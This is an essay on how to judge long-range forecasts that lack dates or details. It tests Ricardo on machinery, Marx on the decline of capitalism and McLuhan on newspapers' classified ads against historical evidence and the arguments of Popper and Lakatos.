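In Allen's explanation, the new technology needed a great deal of capital, and employers could not easily substitute machines for workers or workers for machines. Capital was therefore scarce, and its owners took most of the gains. They saved part of their profits, and by mid-century they had accumulated enough capital for wages to rise along with output. This resembles the offset that Ricardo described, in which owners save more and so hire more, but he expected it "soon" and it took decades. Workers suffer at first in Ricardo's example because the owner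 has put capital into a machine, but in Allen's model because there is not yet enough capital to go with the new technology.

Ricardo had another reason to expect flat wages. Allen notes that Ricardo and Malthus thought the population would grow faster whenever incomes rose, until wages fell back to subsistence. Anyone who cites Engels' pause as proof that Ricardo was right about machines has to explain why it isn't equally good proof that he was right about population.

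In *Considering the counterfactual*, Crafts and Mills (2022) estimate that the English population could grow by 0.4% a year before 1760 without pushing real wages down, and by 1.5% a year afterward. They attribute much of the slow wage growth to a population surge that the new technology did not cause, and calculate that the same surge before industrialization would have been catastrophic for wages. If they are right, the new technology protected workers from a much worse outcome.

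Economic historians also disagree about how slow the growth was. Gregory Clark estimates that real wages rose by 51% between 1815 and 1851, while Feinstein estimates 21% and Allen 25%. The three largely agree about money wages but disagree about prices, especially the price of bread. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's price index, but they report that the collapse in weavers' pay also appears with Clark's. Most series start from day wages, and nobody knows how many days a year people worked. *Unreal wages*, which uses payments to workers hired by the year, concludes that the usual method underestimates workers' incomes during the Industrial Revolution.

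A different objection concerns who got the gains. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that output per worker grew faster than what wages could buy, yet finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true if the price of what workers make falls relative to the price of what they buy. If the price of cloth halves while wages and the price of bread stay the same, a clothmaker who spends his wages on bread is paid the equivalent of twice as much cloth but eats no better. Allen's figures for profits suggest that employers kept the gains at the workers' expense, but on Crafts's account they did not.

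National wage data can't show whether Ricardo had the mechanism right, because all these explanations predict slow wage growth. To test it, a historian would have to find out whether individual firms paid for their machines by cutting the wage fund or out of new profits, and what happened to their output and wage bill over the next few years. Allen's estimate that gross investment rose from about 6% of national output in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s, when profits were growing, suggests that new savings paid for many of the machines, as in Ricardo's milder, gradual case. The evidence therefore fits the direction of his warning better than the £20,000 example, and the cotton trade's soaring output is evidence against the example as a description of what happened there.

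### The growth that the classical economists ruled out

Ricardo was much more wrong about the long run. The historian E. A. Wrigley points out in a VoxEU column that Adam Smith, Malthus and Ricardo all dismissed the possibility of prolonged growth, although it was beginning in their lifetimes.

The classical economists had a good argument that growth would end. Capital and labour can increase without any obvious limit, but land can't, and nearly everything came from land, including food, wool, leather, timber and the wood burned to smelt iron. To produce more, a country had to farm worse land or work its good land harder, and sooner or later each extra effort would yield less. Growth would slow until the economy reached a stationary state, in which Smith expected both wages and profits to be very low. Ricardo thought the laws of nature would make this state permanent.

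Wrigley attributes the failure of this forecast to coal. Before industrialization, almost all energy came from recent plant growth, as food for people, fodder for animals or wood for fires. Coal is plant growth stored over geological time, so a country that burns it does not have to set aside land to grow fuel. Coal supplied only heat until engineers had an effective steam engine, which allowed it to drive machines and, later, trains. In *The Path to Sustained Growth*, Wrigley argues that a railway system or large-scale steelmaking could never have run on the energy plants capture from the sun each year. Economists and historians still disagree about how much coal contributed to Britain's growth.

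The stationary state was itself a forecast of slow, structural decline, with a mechanism that people could check. Its main condition was that production depended on the yearly yield of the land, and that condition was already failing. By Wrigley's figures, coal supplied about half of the energy used in England and Wales in the first decade of the eighteenth century, and nearly four fifths in the first decade of the nineteenth. Ricardo did not have these figures, but he could hardly have missed how important coal was, since shipping it down the east coast had occupied roughly half the tonnage of the merchant fleet more than a century earlier.

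Popper's argument therefore excuses the classical economists only in part. Coal and the steam engine were already in use, but the economists would have had to foresee how far engineers could develop them, and in 1821 a commercially viable steam railway still seemed a fantasy. Food also still came from the land. Ricardo makes the same assumption in the machinery chapter, where he expects food prices to rise as the population grows, wages to rise with them, and employers to turn to machines as a result.

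### Whether the missing detail mattered

Ricardo's chapter did not say which trade was in danger or how long the harm might take to arrive. This mattered little to Parliament, which had to decide whether to restrict machinery, because his argument that restrictions would drive capital abroad did not depend on which trade the machines reached first. But a family in Bolton wondering in 1821 whether to put a son to the loom needed to know that weaving was the trade in danger and that the harm could take longer than a working life to arrive.

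A defender of the strong version can fairly say that some of the best economists in history had a careful theory and plenty of evidence, yet missed the largest rise in living standards up to that time. If they could not state the mechanism of sustained growth, it may be unreasonable to expect anyone today to state the mechanism of an equally large change. But the classical economists were wrong because they trusted a false premise, and a vaguer forecast of the same decline would have been just as false. A prediction in 1821 only that machines would be bad for workers would have been right about the weavers, debatable about everyone else until about 1840, and badly wrong by 1900.

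Ricardo's chapter on machinery better supports the weak version. He could not say which trade would be affected or in which decade, but he said the outcome would depend on whether output fell, how owners paid for their machines and how quickly they saved. McCulloch, who thought him completely mistaken, could see exactly which steps to dispute, and so can an economic historian with a cotton mill's accounts.

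## Marx's forecast of the decline of capitalism

Ricardo expected the owners of machines to save more and soon hire back the workers they had displaced. Karl Marx took up the same problem but thought owners would put most of the new savings into machines as well. In 1867 he made this part of a forecast that capitalism would bring about its own end. His account is structural, in that capitalists bring about this end just by trying to stay in business. Marx gave no date for the end and said almost nothing about the society that would follow. In 1873 he mocked a reviewer who had wanted recipes "for the cook-shops of the future".

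### The chain of argument

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx starts from price competition. Firms win by selling cheaply, which they can do if each worker produces a lot, and that takes machinery and a large scale. So large firms beat small ones, which close or sell out to them. Credit and joint-stock companies, which pool the money of many investors, speed this up. Marx thought the world would still have no railways if it had waited for a few individuals to grow rich enough to build them. He calls the merging of many capitals into a few "centralisation". At its limit, one company would own all the capital in a country.

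As firms mechanize, they spend a smaller share of their capital on wages. Marx imagines a capital of £6,000, with half spent on wages and half on buildings, machines and materials. By the time it has grown to £18,000, only 20% goes on wages. Capital has tripled, but the wage bill has risen by only a fifth, from £3,000 to £3,600. If the number of people who want work has risen by two fifths and wage rates are the same, one in seven has no job.

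This only works if the share of capital spent on wages keeps falling. If it stayed at 20% while capital tripled again, to £54,000, the wage bill would triple too, and employers would soon run short of workers. For the wage bill to grow by only another fifth, wages would have to fall to 8% of capital.

Marx calls the people without steady work the industrial reserve army. Their competition holds down the pay of those who have jobs. When wages rise, employers mechanize further, which refills the reserve. He reports that a shortage of farm workers in the 1850s pushed weekly wages in Wiltshire from 7 shillings to 8. The farmers then brought in more machinery and soon had more labourers than they needed.

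In the final step, a shrinking number of very rich capitalists faces a growing mass of poor workers. The factories have brought these workers together and taught them discipline, so they can organise, revolt and take over the means of production. Marx says little about what comes next, except that people will work cooperatively and hold the land and the means of production in common.

Most of this can be checked against census and tax records long before a revolution. The number of independent firms should fall, the reserve of unemployed workers should grow, and wages should stagnate or fall. Marx also wrote that the mechanism weakens where trade unions bring employed and unemployed workers together, and in colonies where labour is scarce. But he added that his general law is "modified in its working by many circumstances", which he did not analyse. Without a list of them, a reader can't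 tell in advance which failed predictions would count against the law.

### Bigger firms and more owners

Eduard Bernstein, a German socialist who had been close to Marx's co-author Friedrich Engels, checked the forecast against the statistics about thirty years later. In *Evolutionary Socialism* (1899), he accepted that industrial capital was concentrating, but argued that Marx ignored the factors that limited the process, or mentioned them and then left them out of his conclusions. For example, Marx had noted that the number of capitalists tends to grow because capitalist families divide their property and new firms split off from old ones, yet he concluded at the end of his own book that the number shrinks. According to Boudin's summary in *The Theoretical System of Karl Marx* (1907), Bernstein found that concentration was extremely slow and did not happen in every industry.

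Later figures are more favorable to Marx on this link. The economists Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann estimate that the largest 1% of American corporations held about 70% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 97% in the 2010s. This is still far from one company owning everything, and the number of firms grew over the same period. But Marx was right about the direction, for roughly the reason he gave, and few economists of his time thought large firms so important.

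Marx also expected the number of owners to shrink, but the joint-stock company, which he had named as a means of centralisation, meant that it could grow. Bernstein pointed out that an English sewing-thread trust, recently formed by merging competing firms, had 12,300 shareholders, and that the grocery company Lipton had 74,262. He admitted that many of these people were hardly capitalists and that the same rich investor might be counted at several companies. When a socialist newspaper in New York answered with census figures for the number of firms, he objected that his point was about the number of people, not businesses.

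The *Communist Manifesto* of 1848, which Marx quotes near the end of *Capital*, forecast that shopkeepers, artisans and peasants would disappear as classes. Bernstein cited income figures as evidence against this. In England, the number of families with between £150 and £500 a year rose from 300,000 in 1851 to 990,000 in 1881, while the population grew by about 30%. In Saxony, the most industrial state in Germany, the number of people assessed for income tax rose by 37% between 1879 and 1894. The number with more than £2,700 a year rose from 238 to 886.

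Critics disputed his figures for Prussia because the tax rules had changed between the two dates. For a later edition he compared 1892 with 1907, since the same rules applied in both years. Over that period the population grew by a little over 20%, and the number of people with more than £5,000 doubled.

These numbers are strong evidence that the class of rich people was not shrinking. They are weaker evidence about the shopkeepers and artisans, because a general rise in pay puts more incomes above a fixed sum, whoever earns them. Over the next century most peasants and artisans in the rich countries disappeared, but clerks, teachers, engineers and managers multiplied. Bernstein had expected something like this when he wrote that the middle classes were changing their character. A Marxist can answer that a salaried engineer is a proletarian because she lives by selling her labour. The forecast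 came true by that definition, but Marx's last step no longer follows, because it requires workers with little to lose.

### Wages and the reserve army

*Capital* appeared during the long rise in British wages that followed Engels' pause. In the twentieth century the average real wage rose severalfold.

Marx seems to have been right that unemployed workers hold wages down. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips compared British wages and unemployment from 1861 to 1957 and found that money wages rose faster in years when unemployment was low. But the reserve of unemployed workers did not keep growing. In the 1950s and 1960s, after another century of capital accumulation, British unemployment was mostly below 3%.

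The fault probably lies in the step from £6,000 to £18,000. In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor reviewed the record of the rich countries and concluded that capital had grown at about the same rate as output, while wages had taken a fairly steady share of output. If both are true, the wage bill keeps pace with capital, and its proportion doesn't fall from 50% to 20% to 8%. Marx had noted one reason this might happen, which is that machines get cheaper, so the value of a factory's equipment grows much more slowly than the amount of it. He expected this to slow the trend, but the effect seems to have been much larger than he expected.

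### Where the revolutions happened

The two largest revolutions in Marx's name took place in Russia in 1917 and China in 1949, where most people were peasants. Britain never had one. Germany's 1918 revolution removed the emperor but left the factories with their owners.

In *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos says that one of Marxism's famous failures was its prediction that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrial society. When the revolution came in Russia instead, he says, Marxists made up an explanation afterwards.

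The closing chapters of *Capital* don't name a country where revolution would begin, and in the *Manifesto* Marx and Engels had placed their immediate hopes in Germany, which was then behind Britain in industry. The blog Oddly Influenced (2026) points out that by 1877 at the latest Marx had revised his forecast and expected the first potentially successful revolution to start in Russia. In a letter that year, he wrote that Turkish victories in the war with Russia had brought the upheaval years closer. The revolution came forty years later, during a different war, but Marx had revised his forecast before it happened.

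Even if Marx's revision got the country right, a revolution in Russia is poor evidence for his chain, because Russia had a small industrial working class and nothing like the concentrated economy at the chain's end. He also expected a Russian revolution to set off others in the West. After 1917, the risings in Germany failed, and a Soviet republic in Hungary fell after about four months.

### Popper's charge

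Popper's argument about future knowledge applies to any grand forecast of history, but he had a separate complaint about the Marxists. He describes it in a lecture on how he came to his view of what makes a theory scientific (Popper 1957, in *Science*). In Vienna in 1919 he knew many admirers of Marx, Sigmund Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler, who were impressed that these theories seemed to explain everything. A Marxist could find confirmation on every page of a newspaper, including in what the paper left out. Popper came to see this as a weakness. He contrasted it with Einstein's prediction that the sun would bend starlight by a definite amount, which astronomers could have disproved during the 1919 eclipse.

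Popper criticised Marx and Freud for different reasons. He thought that no human behaviour could ever have contradicted Freud's or Adler's theories. Marx's early predictions were testable, and events refuted them, but his followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. Popper calls this a "conventionalist twist". It is always possible, he says, but it saves a theory only by making it less scientific. To prevent it, people have to agree beforehand which observations would refute the theory.

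Popper's history is broadly right, though *Capital* was never as exposed to refutation as Einstein's prediction, because it left those "circumstances" unanalysed. When Popper makes the charge of reinterpretation, his only example of a refuted prediction is Marx's analysis of the coming revolution, and he doesn't describe any particular reinterpretation. The long dispute about impoverishment is a good test of his charge.

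### Poorer, or only poorer by comparison

Many readers took Marx to mean that workers would become poorer in absolute terms, with wages that bought less and less. The *Manifesto* supports this reading, since it describes the worker sinking into pauperism as industry advances. When wages rose, defenders said that Marx had meant relative impoverishment, in which workers might live better than their parents but still fall further behind their employers.

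*Capital* itself supports the relative reading, so Marx's defenders did not have to invent it after wages rose. In 1863 William Gladstone, the finance minister, told Parliament of an "intoxicating" growth in the wealth of the propertied classes and added that the poor had been growing less poor. Marx replied that in that case the working class "has remained relatively just as poor". Elsewhere in the chapter he says that as capital accumulates the worker's lot must grow worse, "be his payment high or low". But Marx also doubted that the poor had become less poor, so readers could find support in the book for either a relative or an absolute reading. Straight after his reply to Gladstone, he cites a London orphanage's accounts to show that the price of necessities had risen by 20% in about nine years.

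The relative reading is a respectable forecast because anyone can check it by comparing wages with output. On Allen's figures, British wages rose about 17% relative to output per worker between 1840 and 1900. Food got cheaper faster than many other goods, so the gain would probably be smaller in money terms. The gap in wealth narrowed later, as the share of personal wealth owned by the richest 1% in Britain fell from roughly 70% before the First World War to about 20% around 1980. Since then inequality has grown in many countries, most of all in the United States, so the relative reading fits the last few decades much better than the previous century.

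Marx's forecast becomes hard to refute when a defender keeps both readings and uses whichever fits the year. Suppose wages rise by 20% while output per worker rises by 50%. The absolute reading fails, but the relative one succeeds. If wages instead fall by 10% in a slump while output per worker falls by 20%, the results are reversed. Someone who accepts either as confirmation can be proved wrong only if wages rise at least as fast as output. That seems to have happened in Britain in the later nineteenth century, which left the defender with a third reading, based on the phrase "be his payment high or low". The phrase may refer to exhausting and degrading work, which could also be tested, for instance by counting hours. The working week in the rich countries fell from around 60 hours to around 40. If the defender replies that shorter hours don't matter either, no evidence could count against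 the forecast.

The blog Oddly Influenced defends Marx by citing his 1850 remark that the propertied classes would try to "bribe the workers" and make their situation tolerable for a time. The welfare state could be such a bribe. The blog restates the forecast to allow workers' wealth to rise for long periods, as long as it has fallen below its starting level when the revolution comes. Nobody can judge this version before the revolution, just as nobody can test a theory about which stars explode on a star that hasn't exploded yet.

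Marx's mechanism could be checked when he stated it, but not after it was revised. A century of rising wages would have counted against the 1867 version, but is compatible with the revised one because the fall may still be to come. The comparison with stars doesn't help, because astronomers can watch other stars explode, while this forecast is about a single final event with no date.

### Telling a revision from an evasion

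Some revisions after a failed prediction are legitimate. In the 1840s, Uranus was not where Newton's laws predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course, and calculated where that planet should be. In 1846, observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. Le Verrier later explained a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet called Vulcan, which nobody ever found. Both revisions were legitimate because astronomers could test them by looking for a planet in a predicted place.

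Lakatos based his test on cases like the discovery of Neptune. He thought Popper was too strict, since scientists rarely drop a good theory because of one awkward fact and usually add a hypothesis to protect it. Lakatos judged such a hypothesis by whether it also led to the discovery of something new or only fit what was already known. He thought Marxists had only ever added hypotheses of the second kind. For example, they used the theory of imperialism to explain why workers in rich countries were better off. In Lenin's version, employers used profits from colonies and other foreign investments to buy off the better-paid workers.

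Lakatos dismisses this quickly, but people can check it, because it implies that wages rose mainly in countries with empires. Sweden had practically no colonies, yet its wages grew faster than Britain's in the late nineteenth century. A Marxist could reply that Sweden profited indirectly by trading with the empires. That may be so, but he would then have to name an industrial country that did not profit and show that its workers stayed poor.

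The bribery defence can pass the same test if its supporters are willing to risk being proved wrong. *Oddly Influenced* suggests that if governments paid for welfare out of fear of communism, the payments should have shrunk once the Soviet Union fell, and America should have seen wider gaps in wealth, a lower real minimum wage and weaker unions. That is a real prediction, although it was made by someone who already knew how the following decades went. The timing fits it poorly, because the American minimum wage reached its highest real value in 1968 and the unionised share of the workforce had been falling since the 1950s, long before the Soviet collapse. Public social spending in the rich countries also took a larger share of national income in 2019 than in 1990.

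Bernstein's revision did better because he said openly which of Marx's claims he was giving up and replaced them with his own expectation that the propertied classes would keep growing and that socialism depended on increasing wealth. Another thirty years of tax returns could have shown that he was wrong. The same blog argues that the welfare states which Popper counted against Marx were a success for the social democrats who came after Bernstein. This is fair, except that social democrats helped to build those welfare states, so they were partly carrying out a plan. Popper called the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts the "Oedipus effect". It may have worked against Marx as well, since the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced social insurance in the 1880s partly to draw workers away from the socialists.

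A defender could therefore say that Marx's forecast failed because people heeded it. If so, wages should have risen mostly where workers organised or governments intervened. Unions explain some of the rise, but fewer than one in ten British workers belonged to a union in the 1880s, when real wages had already been growing for decades.

A weakness of Lakatos's test is that it sets no time limit. He accepts that a new line of research may need decades, and that it isn't dishonest to stay with a failing one as long as the record is public. So the test can show that a theory is doing badly, but not when its supporters should give it up.

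Most of Marx's predictions could be tested without the missing details. Bernstein could check whether the number of property owners was shrinking without a date for the revolution or a description of communism. Only the final prediction, the revolution itself, needed a date, because without one no delay could disprove it. This mattered a great deal to Bernstein's party, which had to decide whether to prepare for a collapse or campaign for reforms. He warned that if the workers waited for capital to abolish the middle classes, they "might really have a long nap".

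## A 1964 forecast that newspapers would lose their classified advertising

Marx forecast the end of a whole economic system, which left his defenders plenty of room to reinterpret him. It is harder to reinterpret a forecast about a single industry, such as the one the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan made in 1964 about newspapers and their classified ads, the short notices that people pay to place under headings such as jobs, cars and flats to let. "The classified ads (and stock-market quotations) are the bedrock of the press," McLuhan wrote in *Understanding Media*. If people ever found another source of easy access to such information, "the press will fold."

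In 1995 Craig Newmark started an email list in San Francisco that became Craigslist, a website where people could post classified ads, mostly for free. It began to spread to other American cities in 2000. Over the next ten years, American newspapers' yearly advertising revenue fell from $49 billion to $26 billion.

McLuhan gave a condition and an outcome, but no technology, company or date. He wrote five years before the first message over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, so Popper's argument about future discoveries excuses him for not naming the technology. It is harder to tell which mechanism he had in mind, because his chapter supports two.

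### Two ways that ads could hold up a newspaper

On one reading, people buy the paper for the ads. Right after the forecast, McLuhan says that radio and television can handle the sports, news, comics and pictures. Readers then need a newspaper only for the small ads and share prices, and they have no reason to keep buying it once another source supplies those. Elsewhere in the chapter he tells a story that fits this reading. During the Second World War, American soldiers received special issues of magazines without the ads, and insisted on having the ads back.

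On the other reading, the ads matter because they bring in the money. A few sentences after the forecast, McLuhan describes the American press as mainly "a free entertainment service paid for by advertisers". In a more explicit passage from 1970, which William Kuhns includes in *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan's quotations*, he says that ads subsidise the newspaper so heavily that it would be cheaper to give it away than to sell it.

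In 2000, American newspapers earned $49 billion from advertisers and only $11 billion from readers. Classified ads brought in 40% of the advertising money, or nearly $20 billion, which was a third of the papers' income from both sources. People selling used cars were therefore helping to pay for town council reporting, whether or not they cared about the council. Once sellers could advertise for free, they stopped paying, even if the journalism was as good as before.

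The two mechanisms imply different orders of decline. If people buy the paper for the ads, readers of the classified section should stop buying it first, and the newsroom should shrink afterwards because it has lost those readers. If the ads pay for the reporting, the newsroom should shrink first, and readers who came for the news should then leave.

People could have looked for evidence before the internet. In 1964, some American towns already had free papers that carried little except advertisements. If one of these papers had taken most of a town's small ads while the local daily kept its staff and readers, that would have counted against McLuhan under either reading.

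McLuhan's forecast did badly on stock quotations, the other half of what he called the bedrock of the press. In the mid-2000s, when investors could look up prices online, many American papers, including the *New York Times*, dropped most of their daily stock tables. This saved the publishers money, because the tables had used a lot of newsprint and earned too little to support the rest of the paper.

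### Craigslist's arrival, city by city

The national fall in advertising revenue is weak evidence for McLuhan's forecast because the internet changed so much else. For example, Athey, Calvano and Gans consider in *The Impact of the Internet on Advertising Markets for News Media* whether newspapers lost advertising revenue because readers switch between news outlets more online. An advertiser who buys space in two outlets may then pay twice to reach the same person, which makes the second advertisement worth less. Newspapers could have lost a great deal of money this way even without Craigslist.

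Craigslist makes a better test because it opened in different cities in different years and carried neither news nor display ads, the larger ads that businesses place beside articles. Seamans and Zhu (2011), in *Technology Shocks in Multi-Sided Markets*, used these features to compare newspapers before and after Craigslist arrived. They separated papers that relied heavily on classified ads from those that did not. Because they could not see each paper's accounts, they counted a paper as reliant if it employed a classified-ad manager.

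Suppose that after Craigslist reaches their cities, papers that rely heavily on classified ads cut the price of an ad from $100 to $70, while other papers cut it from $100 to $90. The $10 fall that both groups share could have many causes. The extra $20 fall at the reliant papers is the estimated effect of Craigslist due to their reliance. This estimate assumes that prices in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, so Seamans and Zhu also accounted for national changes, such as the growth of the job site Monster.com, that could have hit reliant papers harder.

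The final paper, *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets* (2013), estimates that Craigslist saved buyers of classified ads $5.0 billion between 2000 and 2007. NYU Stern's *New Research Looks at Craigslist's Damaging Blow to Local Newspapers* gives the other results. At reliant papers, classified ad prices fell by 20.7%, subscription prices rose by 3.3%, circulation fell by 4.4% and display ad prices fell by 3.1%.

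Losing advertising to a new competitor can lead a newspaper to raise its subscription price. Suppose a paper spends $200 a year printing and delivering copies to one household, charges the household $150, and earns $80 from advertisers for reaching it. That leaves $30 for the newsroom. If the advertising money drops to $20, the paper loses $30 on each subscriber, and selling cheap subscriptions to attract more readers no longer makes sense. The paper raises the price and some readers leave. Businesses then pay less for display ads because fewer people will see them.

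Seamans and Zhu therefore confirm that a rival source of classified ads took money from newspapers, and that this hurt parts of the business where Craigslist did not compete. But the $5.0 billion is small compared with the nearly $20 billion newspapers earned from classified ads in 2000 alone. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that Craigslist was only one of several causes of the national decline. Any alternative source of classified ads would meet McLuhan's condition, including Monster.com and eBay.

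### From the newsroom to the polling station

Seamans and Zhu mostly studied prices. In *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (2021), Djourelova, Durante and Martin examined whether the lost money had been paying for reporting, using yearbook data on more than 1,500 American dailies from 1995 to 2010. Like Seamans and Zhu, they counted a paper as reliant on classified ads if it had a classified-ad manager, but they used its status in 2000, before Craigslist's main expansion, so that a paper that later dismissed its manager because of Craigslist would still count as reliant. In a sample of 262 papers, those with a manager had printed about 35% more pages of classified ads than similar papers without one.

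The comparison would mislead if Craigslist had chosen cities where newspapers were already in trouble. Djourelova and her co-authors found that it arrived earlier in places with more people and more internet providers. After they adjusted for both, its arrival date was unrelated to the local papers' circulation or number of staff.

After Craigslist arrived, papers reliant on classified ads cut about three jobs, or 14% of the 21 that an average paper listed. The yearbooks seem to list mainly managers and editors, so this figure may miss cuts among ordinary reporters. Relative to other papers, the number of political editors at reliant papers fell by about a quarter of the average, while the number of sports and entertainment editors did not clearly change.

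According to the 2021 draft, reliant papers also published about 30% fewer articles that mentioned their state's members of Congress and candidates for Congress. Mentions of national party leaders did not change, probably because papers can buy stories about them from news agencies but have to send their own reporters to cover local politicians. *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization* (Butts 2025), Stanford's later account of the research, puts the average fall in mentions of local congressional candidates at 12%. The two figures may cover different groups of papers, but the lower one is probably better for a reader who wants a single number.

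Djourelova and her co-authors also tested which readers left. Surveys from before Craigslist's expansion had asked people which sections of the paper they read, and the researchers used the answers to work out which kinds of people, by age, education, income and so on, tended to read the general news and which tended to read the classified ads. They then used later surveys to see who had stopped reading newspapers. In places where papers relied on classified ads, the decline came from the kinds of people who tended to read the news. Likely readers of the classified ads were no more likely to leave than anyone else. The test is indirect, because the researchers had to predict what each person would have read, but it favours the explanation that the ads subsidised the news over the idea that readers bought the paper for its ads. In the version published in 2025, the loss of readers is again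 concentrated among people with a strong interest in politics.

In counties with papers that relied on classified advertising, fewer people split their vote between one party's presidential candidate and the other party's candidate for Congress. The drop was 13% of the average gap between the two votes. The probability that an ideologically extreme candidate reached the general election for the House of Representatives rose by about 7 percentage points, from an average of 74%. That average is high because Djourelova and her co-authors defined "extreme" broadly. They placed candidates on a scale according to who gave them money, and counted everyone outside the middle half of the candidates in 2000 as extreme. They found no firm evidence that turnout fell.

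The study's explanation is that voters who know little about the local candidates rely on party labels and can't easily tell a moderate from an extremist. This is plausible, and the study found no sign that people made up for the missing coverage by reading more news online. Still, this is the link in the argument furthest from the newspapers' financial accounts, and many other things influenced American elections in those years.

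### Where McLuhan went too far

McLuhan was right that another source of classified ads would badly damage newspapers, and there is good evidence for the mechanism he described in 1970. But he said the press would fold, and Djourelova and her co-authors found no effect on the number of newspapers in a county up to 2010. The papers survived with fewer staff and less coverage of local politics.

Many newspapers closed later. According to Northwestern University's journalism school, the United States lost more than a third of its newspapers between 2005 and 2024. Defending McLuhan's forecast by saying it only needed more time would make it hard to refute, as the same kind of extension did for Marx's. The later closures also had another cause, because by then Google and Facebook had taken much of the display advertising as well. Butts likewise writes that Craigslist may not have put many papers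 out of business by itself.

McLuhan also left out a condition. A newspaper that loses its advertisers folds only if nobody else will pay for it. The *New York Times* attracted millions of online subscribers and now earns more from readers than from advertisers. A paper in a town of 30,000 has far fewer potential subscribers. If McLuhan had added "unless readers will pay the difference", he could have predicted which papers were in most danger.

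Seamans and Zhu found that newspapers tried to charge readers more, but Djourelova and her co-authors, using more years of data, found no clear rise in subscription prices. It is therefore uncertain how often publishers responded by raising prices. It is fairly clear that they cut staff.

For most people, the missing date did no harm. A reporter who took his first job in 1964 could have worked for thirty-five years and retired before Craigslist reached his city. The people who most needed a warning were those who bought newspapers after 2000, and by then they could see the condition in McLuhan's forecast coming true. In 2006, the newspaper company McClatchy paid about $4.5 billion for a larger chain, Knight Ridder. McClatchy went bankrupt in 2020. Its directors needed to ask in 2006 how much of Knight Ridder's income came from ads that people could now place for free, and they didn't need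 a date from McLuhan to ask that.

### The forecasts that nobody quotes

The media critic Dan Kennedy came across the passage while struggling through *Understanding Media*, much of which he thought absurd. In *McLuhan on the future of newspapers*, Kennedy (2011) asked whether McLuhan had been prescient or merely lucky.

Some people noticed McLuhan's newspaper forecast long before Craigslist. Kuhns records that in April 1969 Peter C. Newman, the editor of the *Toronto Star*, told McLuhan that he was "haunted" by it. But an editor had reasons to remember a threat to newspapers, and his fear is not evidence that McLuhan's forecasts were usually right. In the same chapter of *Understanding Media*, McLuhan also predicted that children "will be paid to learn", which has not generally happened, and few people quote that.

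Selection can also favour bad predictions. The New Statesman (2016) listed bad predictions about the internet, including a 1995 remark by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web. He looked forward to the day his daughter would find a rolled-up colour screen in her cereal packet. The magazine referred readers who wanted more to Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*, which holds over 4,200 statements made by about 1,000 people between 1990 and 1995.

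A collection that large can support almost any story. If only 1% of the statements came true, the 42 successes would be enough for a long article about visionaries who foresaw the internet, and the other 4,158 would be more than enough for a *New Statesman* article about failed predictions.

Scoring the whole database would be more useful than either article, but the score would still describe a particular group of forecasters. Elon University gathered the statements from nearly 500 publications and chose those years because they were the internet's "awe" stage. People who expected computer networks to change very little probably had less reason to write about them, and editors probably had less reason to publish what they wrote.

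To be scored, a forecast must also be specific enough to be proved wrong. According to the publisher's summary of *Imagining the Internet* (2005), a book that revisits such predictions, people in the early 1990s expected 500 channels of high-definition interactive television, a paperless society, the death of privacy and world peace. Anyone can count television channels or look up paper consumption, and world peace has plainly not arrived, but scorers could disagree about whether privacy has died.

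A scorer who leaves out the vague statements can make the forecasters look much better than they were. Suppose 40 of 100 statements are clear enough to judge and 24 of those came true. The success rate is 60% if the scorer ignores the vague ones and 24% if she counts them as failures. The second figure is more relevant to the vagueness objection, because only 24 of the 100 statements would have given a reader at the time a correct and usable forecast.

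Elon University (2020) later compared some expert forecasts with what happened. In four surveys between 2005 and 2011, the university and the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, had asked experts what life would be like in 2020. The review covers eight trends that the researchers chose from those surveys, so it can show how particular forecasts turned out but cannot be used to calculate a success rate for all of them.

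Scoring a complete list avoids this problem. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright reported that a panel had judged every item and found that fewer than half had arrived on time, though about 80% of those in computing and communications had.

That last figure is a problem for the reply from history, because the internet came out of computing and communications, the field on the list where the 1967 forecasts did best. Steady improvement in electronics probably made those forecasts easier, and one optimistic list can't show how well forecasters do in general. Kahn and Wiener were also predicting what engineers would build, so their 80% doesn't show whether they could have predicted the effects of computers on newspapers or elections. The Elon material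 doesn't allow a fair comparison between technical and social forecasts either. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, reviewed the record of long-range forecasting in 2019 and found that many old forecasts were too imprecise to judge.

### How a mechanism helps with selection

Even without a reliable success rate, readers can do better than trusting every forecaster whose prediction came true. Suppose that 1,000 people each make one forecast. Twenty of them understand the subject and are right 60% of the time, while the other 980 are right 10% of the time. The first group produces 12 correct forecasts and the second produces 98, so a correct forecast picked at random has an 89% chance of being a lucky guess.

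Now suppose she keeps only the correct forecasts that came with the right reason. People who understand the subject will usually pass, so say 10 of their 12 forecasts remain. Lucky guessers will usually fail, so say 10 of their 98 remain. Half of the remaining forecasts then come from people who understood the subject. The numbers are invented, but that share rises whenever people who understand the subject are more likely than lucky guessers to give the right reason. A forecaster who gives only a direction can't pass this test, even if the forecast turns out to be correct.

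McLuhan's forecast passes, but imperfectly. His two famous sentences leave unclear whether readers or advertisers would leave first. Taken alone, they fit the wrong mechanism, readers leaving first, slightly better because they refer to access to information. He describes the right mechanism a few lines later and again in a 1970 remark.

### What somebody did foresee about the internet

Before the internet existed, McLuhan described most of the mechanism by which it would reshape newspapers. This is a counterexample to the strong version of the reply from history, which depends on the claim that nobody could have stated in checkable form how the internet would reshape institutions.

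The mechanism was knowable in 1964, however McLuhan came to think of it. Any publisher could have checked the accounts to see how much of the paper's income came from small ads, and asked which reporters it would have to dismiss without them. The answer would have been roughly right for the next thirty years, whatever technology eventually took the ads away. So even if McLuhan's forecast was one lucky guess among hundreds of bold remarks, as a defender of the strong version might argue, publishers could still have foreseen what losing the ads would do.

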